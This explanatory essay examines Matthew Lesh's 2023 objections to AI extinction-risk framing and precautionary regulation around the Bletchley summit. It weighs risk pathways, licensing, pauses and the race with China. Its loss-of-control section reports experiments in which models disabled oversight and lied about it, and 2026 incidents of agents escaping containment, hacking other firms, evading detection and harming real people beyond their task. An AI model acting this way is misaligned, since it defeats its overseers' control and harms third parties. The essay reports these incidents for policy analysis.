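# Matthew Lesh's critique of AI existential-risk framing around the 2023 Bletchley summit

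## What Lesh said in 2023 and what he was answering

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a warning about it in May 2023. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak repeated the warning in October, and his government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Matthew Lesh, who worked for a free-market think tank, was among those who objected. He thought extinction from AI was implausible and that policy based on fear of it would do more harm than good.

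Lesh was then Director of Public Policy and Communications at the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a London charity whose stated mission is to explain the role of markets in solving economic and social problems. He had previously been head of research at the Adam Smith Institute, also a free-market group, and a research fellow at the Institute of Public Affairs in Australia. According to *Matthew Lesh*, a profile by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, he now leads the London expansion of Freshwater Strategy, a polling and advisory firm. Technology regulation was already his regular subject in 2023. On 5 May, more than three weeks before the extinction warning, he hosted the IEA's *Should we regulate AI?* (2023), a podcast episode with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute in Washington on whether heavy-handed rules would hurt the industry.

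### The white paper and the extinction statement

Government policy that spring was close to what Lesh wanted. On 29 March the UK government presented to Parliament *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper setting out its intended policy. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, a scholarly assessment of the plan, describes it as the continuation of a "sector-led approach". Existing regulators would each deal with the AI risks within their own remit. For example, the medicines regulator would look at a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator at a lending model. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, reported that ministers were wary of setting up a new regulator and of making rules for the industry legally binding.

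Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Hayward, more than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman, head of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. The signatories did not explain in it how an AI might kill everyone, and they did not ask for any particular law.

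In *We shouldn't take those predicting the AI doomsday too seriously*, a column for the London newspaper City AM that week, Lesh wrote that AI developers and experts wanted politicians to follow their "regulatory diktats". The short statement he was answering proposed no regulations. The proposals he went on to attack came from elsewhere. Microsoft had suggested licensing, which would require developers to get official permission before building or releasing a model, and Elon Musk and others had called for a six-month pause. Lesh opposed both, in part because he expected licensing to bring regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. He wrote little about extinction itself beyond saying that plausible scenarios were lacking.

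Lesh spent far more of the column on AI's benefits. He wrote that ChatGPT was already a research assistant for writers and a tutor for students. In March it had diagnosed a blood condition in a dog after vets had missed it. In a study released in April, its written medical advice scored higher than that of human doctors for both quality and empathy, and in May a man paralysed in a motorcycle accident walked again after surgery involving AI. Lesh then said AI might bring mass automation, higher productivity and incomes, and new cancer drugs. The examples are uneven as evidence, since the dog's diagnosis is a single anecdote, but they matter to his argument because they are the kind of benefits he thought people would lose through delay.

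Lesh still wanted some rules for AI. He conceded that the technology would be disruptive and that bad actors would exploit it, as they had exploited the printing press and the internet. He proposed enforcing existing law, having developers build safety features into their products, and letting the industry govern itself. He called the white paper "a sensible path", in contrast to the "heavy-handed" regulator that he said the European Union was proposing. He argued that policymakers should manage "actual risks" and base nothing on "dystopian sci-fi movies". He concluded that the "real danger to humanity may not be AI" but the people who would regulate it out of existence.

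Lesh's employer, the Institute of Economic Affairs, promoted the column under a harsher heading, *Death by AI*, subtitled "a regulatory sham". It introduced the column as a piece about "fear mongering", words Lesh had not used there but did use in October.

### Sunak's speech

By October the Prime Minister's position on AI had shifted. A week after the extinction statement, Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that talk of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak, until then known as a friend of the technology industry, into action. Sunak was hoping to persuade President Biden that Britain should lead the world on AI guidelines, apparently with limited success. The summit gave him another way to take that lead, and he explained his reasons for holding it at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before it began.

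Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began optimistically, describing an eye hospital that was training a model to predict strokes and Parkinson's disease from a single picture of the eye. He then warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks and fraud, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. On this last danger, he quoted the extinction statement in full, but said that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still argued for acting, because the consequences would be so serious that a low probability was no excuse for ignoring them, and because the warning came from many of the biggest developers of the technology.

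Sunak announced mild action. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", which he called a point of principle, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet understood. He offered testing instead. Only the developers were then testing their models, and Sunak did not think the country should rely on them "marking their own homework". The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and it would now establish an AI Safety Institute, a state body that would examine new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, a report for The Spectator, Heale (2023) wrote that "Dr Doom" seemed a fair nickname for the Prime Minister at certain points, but noted that Sunak's solution was research and collaboration with other governments.

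### The response of 26 October

Lesh answered within hours. A public-sector news service carried the Institute of Economic Affairs' *AI overregulation risks human progress* (2023) at 2.52 that afternoon. His statement is two paragraphs long, and much of the first praises Sunak. Lesh said Sunak was right to stress AI's "immense opportunities", and named self-driving cars, better diagnosis and personalised learning as examples. He said Sunak was "also right" about innovation and about not rushing to regulate. He then warned that "precautionary overregulation" could hinder progress, damage inbound investment and turn Britain into "an AI backwater".

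Precautionary controls restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm, usually through licences, compulsory tests before release or a pause. Sunak had announced none of these. Lesh was therefore warning against a step that the Prime Minister had just declined to take, and the two men agreed that day about new law.

Lesh's second paragraph invokes the Greek myth of Prometheus, who defied the gods of Olympus and gave humanity fire. Lesh drew from it that technology has "always been a force for good and evil". Fire cooks food and burns down houses, and people kept it and learned to deal with the harm. He accepted that AI safety measures would likewise be necessary "to tackle specific problems as they arise". He then used fire in a different sense, warning that "fear mongering" "risks setting fire" to the industry. He left out the gods' punishment of Prometheus, whom they chained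 to a rock for an eagle to feed on. The comparison suits harms that a society can survive and learn from, and Lesh and the signatories of the extinction statement disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would be one of them.

Lesh did not say whom he was accusing of fear mongering. The think tank presented his words as a reply to Sunak's remark that humanity could lose control of superintelligent AI, which suggests that he meant the Prime Minister. If so, the charge does not fit well with a speech in which Sunak called the danger unlikely and said that he did not want to be alarmist. Lesh may equally have meant the wider alarm since May. His phrase "as they arise" marks a clearer difference from Sunak, who wanted the state to look for dangers in new models before the public could use them. Lesh spoke of measures for problems that had already appeared. He did not, however, object to the AI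 Safety Institute, which he did not mention.

The Institute of Economic Affairs' record of the press coverage, *Matthew Lesh quoted in Sky News and Guido Fawkes*, left out the praise and repeated only the two sentences about specific problems and fear mongering. Anyone who learned of his position there would have thought he was more straightforwardly opposed to the speech than he was.

Others also criticised Sunak that day. The Institute for Government (2023), a research body that studies how Whitehall works, noted that the summit had already drawn complaints about a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks", a framing that also made Lesh uncomfortable. About an hour after Lesh's statement, Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) carried a response from Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who attacked the line that Lesh had applauded.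 Mittelstadt thought it was "overly bleak" to say that nobody understood AI well enough to legislate, and that this ignored years of research on how the technology works and on its social and ethical risks.

Mark Littlewood, Director General of the Institute of Economic Affairs and Lesh's superior there, expected the government's restraint to wear off. He wrote in The Times, as quoted in the institute's *The UK risks leading the world in overregulating tech*, that Britain would probably begin with a balanced approach and then apply a "ratchet effect". The forecast was Littlewood's, not Lesh's, but it helps explain why someone at the same institute might answer a speech against hasty regulation with a warning about overregulation.

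Lesh's article for the website CapX at the end of October is about another bill, on competition law for large technology companies, and mentions neither AI risk nor Bletchley. The Institute of Economic Affairs reprinted it as *Unaccountable regulators must not be allowed to strangle innovation and investment*. It focuses on regulators' discretion. The government planned to let the Competition and Markets Authority choose which firms to regulate, design rules for each and issue very large fines, with appeals confined to questions of procedure. Lesh wanted judges to be able to review the substance of its decisions. He remarked of the regulator that nobody likes an external judge to mark their homework, a figure of speech Sunak had used that week about AI companies.

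Matthew Lesh's author page at The Spectator lists pieces on housing, encryption and smoking, but none on AI. The known record of his views on AI and extinction in 2023 therefore consists of two short texts, the City AM column and the October statement. The column is much more detailed, but it appeared five months before the summit and was not about it.

### What the summit produced

The summit dealt with frontier AI, the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. On the first day, according to the UK government (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a shared account of the opportunities and risks of these models and the need to work together on them. The 28 countries included the United States and China.

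A smaller group met on the second day, without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that Sunak came away with an agreement between governments and companies to work together on testing models before release, and a promise from leading developers to "deepen access" to their frontier models. These commitments were voluntary, and Quartz noted that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that they had launched the AI Safety Institute and encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science.

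Extinction took up less of the discussion than the publicity had suggested. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington policy institute, sorts the talks into four subjects: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. On rogue AI, delegates thought current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and posed no existential risk. They were more suspicious of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can withdraw such a model after a dangerous capability is found. The sharpest disagreement, by CSIS's account, was over whether the focus on frontier models drew attention away from present harms such as bias. Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, raised the same complaint in a speech in London on the first day. She asked whether it is not "existential for him" when a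 faulty algorithm throws a pensioner off his healthcare plan.

The summit did not lead to licensing, compulsory tests or a pause, and Britain kept to that course for some time afterwards. The government renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute in 2025, and in June of that year the New Statesman (2025) wrote that it had "no regulatory teeth". The Labour government had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but progress was slow. Sunak, by then out of office, had moved very close to Lesh's position on new law. "The right thing to do here is not to regulate," he told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, because companies such as OpenAI, which had volunteered for testing, were working well with the researchers in London who tested their models.

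## Whether extinction from AI is a plausible risk

Lesh argued against the risk of extinction in only a few sentences of his City AM column. He wrote that there is "a lack of plausible scenarios" in which a computer system, even one as powerful as AI, could end humanity. He implied that people who fear otherwise got the idea from science fiction. He also argued that AI will disrupt society and bad actors will exploit it, as happened with the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet.

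Lesh offers something like an argument only for the historical comparison, and even there he just names the three precedents. He asserts that plausible scenarios are lacking but doesn't show where any scenario proposed by researchers fails. His charge about science fiction is mostly a matter of tone. He opens with a line from a Terminator film and then warns against basing policy on such films, but an idea can appear in a film and still be true. The worry also predates the films by decades. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley, trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

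The extinction statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which Lesh called "perhaps a mistaken comparison" because governments do not seem to take those dangers very seriously either. This complaint about governments has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, another reply to the 2023 warnings, contains a fuller version of Lesh's first claim. It goes through the rhetorical questions in that spring's call for a pause, about propaganda, lost jobs and non-human minds that might replace people, and finds that none of them "outline a specific pathway to extinction" and that they left readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing they could act on. This was a fair criticism of the one-sentence extinction statement.

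### The pathways in the government's papers

British officials described some pathways that October. The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) came out the day before Sunak's speech. Its authors at the Government Office for Science had consulted more than 50 experts, and they set out three ways in which AI might become catastrophic:

- **Misalignment:** a highly autonomous system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and nobody can correct it or switch it off.
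- **Single point of failure:** one company gets so far ahead that its model runs many key systems, which then fail together in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance:** people give AI more and more control over critical systems that they do not fully understand, until they cannot take it back.

So by October it was wrong to say that nobody had proposed a scenario, though Lesh could still say that none was likely. The UK Government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper released with the speech, was close to his view. It reported that many experts saw "few plausible routes" to an existential threat, which is nearly his own phrase, and concluded only that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future models. That is a low bar, since many things that will never happen can't be ruled out. But the paper said that the risks needed further research "regardless of likelihood", while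 Lesh thought that the shortage of plausible scenarios was a reason to turn to other things.

### Biological and cyber attack

Misuse can occur even if an AI does what it is told. Someone who wants to kill many people asks a model for help, and its advice makes up for the training he lacks. He obtains the materials, does the laboratory work and releases a disease that spreads faster than health authorities can contain it. The scenario depends on the assumption that a lack of expertise is what now holds such people back. If the obstacles are instead equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, better advice makes much less difference.

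There is good evidence that models have the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an international group of experts warned in April 2026 that AI's progress at tasks such as pathogen design was lowering the expertise needed for misuse.

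It is less clear that this knowledge helps an untrained person in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is probably the best evidence on Lesh's side of the biological question, because it measured what people could do and not just what a model could answer. Still, a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and the result does not cover people who already have laboratory training. Bengio and colleagues describe mixed results from other studies. In one, models without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on tasks standing in for acquiring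 a weapon, while earlier studies found little or no effect.

Extinction would also require much more than a successful attack. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) argued that wiping out the species would not be easy. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be one of the worst events in history, but most of humanity would survive it. Lesh's claim is therefore fairly strong if it means that misuse is unlikely to kill everyone. It is much weaker as a reason to dismiss the danger, since a government would also want to prevent the smaller catastrophe.

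In the cyber scenario, a model finds flaws in widely used software and helps to write attacks. Criminals or a hostile state then use them against power, hospitals and banks faster than anyone can repair the damage. This assumes that AI helps attackers more than defenders, but defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first. The UK Government's 2023 discussion paper described it as uncertain which side would benefit more, and Bengio and colleagues were still unsure in 2026. By then, an AI agent in one competition had identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations.

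Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of cyberattack faster or larger in scale, rather than creating new ones. They could not tell how much more frequent AI had made attacks, because better detection might also explain the rise. Cyberattacks are a serious and growing security problem, but one would probably threaten humanity's survival only as part of something larger, such as a war or an AI system trying to escape control.

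### Loss of control

When Lesh wrote of a computer system ending humanity, he presumably had something like loss of control in mind. This scenario has more steps:

1. A developer trains a model that ends up with a goal the developer did not intend.
2. Testing misses the problem, because the model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested.
3. The developer or a customer gives the model wide access, for example to cloud computing, payments or other companies' systems.
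4. Human oversight gets in the way of the model's goal, so it conceals its actions, copies itself elsewhere or disables the controls.
5. It gains enough power over weapons, finance or infrastructure to do irreversible harm, and every attempt to stop it fails.

Bengio and colleagues group the assumptions into three conditions. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Extinction would require all three, and the resulting harm would also have to kill everyone.

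Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that demonstrates this tendency. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned the wrong goal, and nothing in its training had revealed the mistake. In another experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. That instruction makes such behavior more likely, so the result is better evidence of what models can do than of what they would do in ordinary use.

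Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time of writing could not cause a loss of control, mainly because they were not capable enough. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably manage some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent computers. Bengio and colleagues added that the length of task an agent could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their evidence predates December 2025.

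Events in 2026 have narrowed the gap. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* how agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledged in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. In December, the Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

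*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September, described incidents from that year in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". These are real examples of the scenario's middle steps, which Lesh could reasonably have called speculative in 2023. The final step remains hypothetical. The British institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and was resuming most of its evaluations by the start of October, which it could not have done if people had truly lost control.

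There is also a slower version, in which no system rebels. Companies and governments hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better than the staff it replaces, and competitors feel they have to follow. Over time it becomes too hard to take the decisions back, even if many people can see that things are going wrong. The UK Government's discussion paper compared this with climate change. This scenario assumes that competition will keep overriding caution and that dependence could become permanent. The comparison with science fiction fits this version especially badly because it involves ordinary commercial pressure.

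### The printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet

Lesh argues that people suffered some harm from past disruptive technologies, but adapted and ended up better off. That is a reasonable starting point for most of what AI does, because societies have dealt with fraud, lost jobs and misinformation before, with some success.

For the analogy to fail, AI would have to differ from earlier technologies in at least one of three ways. It might act on goals of its own, whereas a printing press has no goals and cannot resist being turned off. The 2026 incidents suggest that this difference already exists to some degree. It might cause a harm so large that nobody could learn from it afterwards. Or it might improve faster than institutions can adjust. Industrialisation took generations, but Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, says in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary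 report on AI governance* (2026) that AI is outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

Lesh picked three precedents that could not have killed everyone. He left out nuclear weapons, which the extinction statement had mentioned and which governments do not leave to ordinary trial and error. Any list of past technologies is also biased, because nobody would be around to cite one that had ended humanity. Most inventions have been survivable, but it doesn't follow that all future ones will be.

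Even the internet is a mixed example. Its designers did not expect people to abuse it and built it without security in mind. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the public suffers cyberattacks and other harms every day as a result. On his account, people did adapt to the internet, as Lesh says, but they would have been better off if someone had thought about the dangers earlier.

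### How far the experts diverge

Experts disagree widely about the odds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the alarm in September 2026, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Bengio and colleagues note that other experts find such outcomes implausible because they think either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

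These numbers are personal judgements that nobody can check against past extinctions, and people do not always mean the same thing by "catastrophe" and "extinction". Lesh's supporters could also point to the UK Government's annex, which says that AI companies benefit when investors think their models are powerful, and that this is very likely to influence what industry figures say. That is some reason to discount what Altman and Hassabis say, but less reason to discount someone who resigns over the danger.

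The estimates do show that Lesh was too confident when he told readers that if they believed AI would destroy humanity, they were "probably wrong". A 10% or 20% risk is strictly compatible with that sentence, but it would also be an extraordinary danger. His column treats an unlikely event as negligible, and most people who worry about extinction also think it is unlikely.

### Present harms and the defence of the summit

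Many of the summit's critics disliked its focus on catastrophe, as Lesh had disliked the extinction statement, but they wanted the opposite remedy. Brent Mittelstadt had already complained that Sunak's speech ignored years of research. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, he asked why ministers were so reluctant to regulate when they already knew about the harms of existing systems and had ways to address them. He said frontier AI should not become "an excuse to avoid regulating the well-established harms of today's AI systems". His colleague Heloise Stevance agreed with Lesh that some of the talk was "closer to sci-fi than real life", but she worried that a few companies would control tools built on the work of many people.

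These critics agree with Lesh that extinction is a distraction, but for different reasons. Lesh thinks it distracts from AI's benefits, while Mittelstadt thinks it distracts from the people AI harms. Lesh's column lists bias with killer robots, unemployment, misinformation and cheating at school as examples of a public mood in which "AI can do no right". Mittelstadt considers bias a real problem that calls for legislation. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting that extreme risks are possible but arguing that limited resources should go to more urgent harms first.

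Work on present harms and work on future risks overlap to some extent. Officials argued in the UK Government's annex that addressing today's problems is good preparation for future ones, and that it would be inefficient to neglect clear risks while chasing unpredictable ones. A government that learns to test a model for bias also gains people who know how to test models. But a rule about biased lending decisions would do little to stop an AI agent from escaping its developer's computers, so governments still have to divide money and attention between the two.

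Martin's position is the hardest for Lesh to answer, because Martin shared much of his scepticism about extinction and still defended the summit. Martin said that he was "not a 'doomer'", that killer robots were not high on his list of worries and that hype does harm. He recalled that governments had once warned, sincerely and wrongly, of a "Cyber 9/11", and had neglected the ordinary software flaws that led to industrial-scale data theft. He supported the summit because AI raised many separate problems, from disinformation to easier access to biological weapons, which he believed were manageable if governments and companies worked on them together, and because the alternative was no summit at all. He thought the real disagreement was over how to divide limited effort, and that "even the wildest optimist" would accept some monitoring of existential risk.

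## Whether precautionary controls would do more harm than good

Lesh accepted some precautions too. He favoured enforcement of existing law, built-in safety features, self-governance, and measures for specific problems "as they arise". He gave no detail about any of these and did not say what should happen to a developer that left out the safety features.

Lesh discussed regulation and the fears behind calls for it, including existential risk, with Adam Thierer on the Institute of Economic Affairs podcast in May 2023. Thierer later wrote on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most regulation of technology, that he had praised Britain for encouraging a better "innovation culture" than the Biden administration. He recorded only his own opinions, so the City AM column remains the best guide to what Lesh thought.

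Lesh objected to stricter rules, arguing that delay would deprive people of real benefits, licensing would protect the biggest companies, a pause would help China and Russia, and overregulation would leave Britain "an AI backwater".

### The cost of delay

The first objection depends on AI being useful, which Lesh supported mostly with medical examples. These are weaker than they sound. The one about a dog came from its owner's social media post. He had typed the dog's blood results into ChatGPT, which suggested a possible cause that a vet then confirmed.

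The study of medical advice was Ayers and colleagues' *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023). They took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers, and asked health professionals to compare the doctors' replies with ChatGPT's. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's replies about 79% of the time. But the doctors were volunteers writing short replies, ChatGPT's replies were much longer, and the researchers did not measure whether either kind of advice improved patients' health.

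*Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* (Lorach et al., 2023) documents the paralysed man's recovery. Implants picked up signals from his brain, and an algorithm turned them into stimulation of his spinal cord. The study involved one patient, and the algorithm had little in common with the large general-purpose models that people were proposing to license or pause.

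*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) provides much better evidence, from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, although that difference was not statistically significant. If the result holds elsewhere, a health service that delays such a system for a year will miss some cancers it could have found. Lesh was right that delay can hurt people, but this is a specialised medical tool, and a rule for frontier models would probably not apply to it.

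Microsoft proposed a rule of that kind in May 2023. It wanted licences for highly capable foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which products like ChatGPT run. As Lesh described it, a developer would notify the authorities before building a model, assess its risks, test it internally and externally, and monitor it afterwards. He predicted "many months if not years of regulatory wrangling" before something like ChatGPT could come out. He gave no basis for the estimate, and Britain has never tried such a system, so nobody can check it directly.

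The nearest evidence concerns Europe's existing rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 cases they found. So companies do hold products back because of rules, as Lesh said they would. One of the researchers, John Lidiard, told Markeviciute (*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, 2026) that policymakers should consider such delays when designing AI rules.

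However, most of these delays came from existing data protection law, and Lesh wanted governments to enforce existing law instead of writing new rules for AI. The delays were also mostly tolerable. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time, and the companies did not delay or withhold any public release in Britain or the EU in the first five months of 2026.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. This is only weakly reassuring, because the "heavy-handed" European regime that Lesh warned about in 2023 has barely started. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but regulators could not enforce them until a year later, after the study had ended. The EU has also put off another part of the Act by 16 months, according to eTrade for all, an initiative on digital trade.

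### Licensing and the biggest companies

Lesh expected licensing to help the "powerful incumbents", who would develop "cosy relationships" with regulators while compliance costs kept start-ups out. He had some reason to be suspicious, since Microsoft was proposing rules for a market in which it was already strong, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI also openly advocated licensing in 2023.

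A rule can be good even if a company favours it out of self-interest. Platformer's newsletter *The case for a little AI regulation* made this point during the Bletchley summit, adding that some challengers to the biggest companies were also asking governments to step in. Legislators can also exempt small companies. Illinois requires annual outside audits only for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement therefore cannot keep start-ups below that threshold out of the market, though it may still bring auditors too close to the large companies.

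Illinois is one of three American states with a law on frontier models. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, with audits in Illinois starting a year later (DLA Piper, 2026). All three require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. None creates a licensing system like the one Microsoft proposed. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. The state is considering going further, and in November the Governor's office announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards.

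In these states, companies have mostly shaped the rules by weakening them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators watered down California's law after industry lobbying. The governor vetoed an earlier Californian bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators in California and New York also dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their final texts. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" passed. OpenAI then endorsed the Illinois law, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. Established firms did influence the rules, as Lesh feared, but they used that influence to get lighter rules rather than the heavy ones he had predicted they would gain from.

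The EU's law is broader than any of the American state laws. It covers smaller models and harms such as large-scale manipulation, whereas the state laws deal with catastrophes on the scale of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars of damage. So far, neither approach has clearly slowed the release of a frontier model or prevented a disaster. The American laws have at least made companies disclose information they could previously keep private.

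Voluntary arrangements can become cosy too. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Guardian report that British officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. If that is right, the companies already have leverage over the state, because they can stop cooperating whenever they dislike what it does. Lesh did not consider this problem when he recommended self-governance.

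Lesh returned to the subject of dominant companies in August 2025, when Britain's competition regulator was about to give Google's search engine a special status that would let the regulator intervene in how it works. In *CMA's Google crackdown will put the UK's AI revolution on hold*, published in City AM, Lesh argued that technology giants tend to fall without help from regulators. Nokia lost to Apple and Android, Myspace lost to Facebook, and AI chatbots were now threatening Google. He also thought the regulator's inquiry into cloud computing relied on a view of the market that predated ChatGPT, and that intervention would discourage companies from building AI infrastructure in Britain.

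Lesh worried in 2023 about protecting incumbents, but in 2025 he argued against restraining one. These positions are compatible if regulation is what makes dominance last. His underlying complaint was also the same, since his 2025 column objected to "pre-emptive interventions at lower evidential standards". He also wrote there that the EU's competition rules had already forced Google to delay AI tools in the EU. GovAI found little sign of such an effect, but it counted model releases, while Lesh was writing about Google's products. The column does not discuss extinction, so it doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about it.

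### A pause and the race with China

Lesh wrote, incorrectly, that Elon Musk and others had called for "a pause of all AI development for six months". The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signatories stated that they did not want to pause AI development in general. Under their proposal, people could still have used ChatGPT and researchers could still have built medical tools, so the pause would not have threatened most of the benefits that Lesh listed.

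Lesh's main objection to a pause was that it would fail. Policymakers are "largely powerless to resist the march of AI", he wrote, and if they tried, Western developers would build open-source systems underground while China and Russia got "a free kick". Yet he ended the same column by warning about people who would regulate AI "out of existence". Taken literally, these claims contradict each other, because policymakers who are powerless to stop AI can't regulate it out of existence.

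They fit together if he meant that no single government can stop the world from developing AI, but any government can stop its own people from benefiting. This is a sensible position and probably the one he held. But it makes his last line an exaggeration, since the "danger to humanity" would be a danger only to the country that writes the bad rules. "Largely powerless" is also too strong for the United States. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export directive blocking people who were not US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic withdrew both models.

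The race argument has become stronger since 2023. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI (2026) found a longer gap in cyber capabilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If American laboratories alone stopped for six months, Chinese developers could catch up in most areas and perhaps move ahead. But they might also slow down if they rely on learning from American models, so the gap is only a rough guide to how quickly they would catch up.

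*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) explains that once the Chinese company DeepSeek had openly released its R1 model in January 2025, an American laboratory gained less time by withholding a similar one. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, published the weights of Kimi K3 online eleven days after announcing it. Lesh was wrong, however, about development moving underground, because these companies published their models openly and no pause had driven them to do so.

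A three-month lead over open-weight models is also a reason to worry. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, an open-weight model may well have it within the year, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Restricting the closed model delays the spread of the ability by only a few months, but those months can be useful. When Anthropic found in April 2026 that Mythos could discover thousands of software flaws, the company gave selected companies early access so that they could prepare their defences before others had the same ability.

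The race argument therefore works best against one country pausing alone. It applies much less to safety tests that take a few weeks, or to an agreement that includes China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Lesh did not discuss either in the column.

### Waiting for problems to arise

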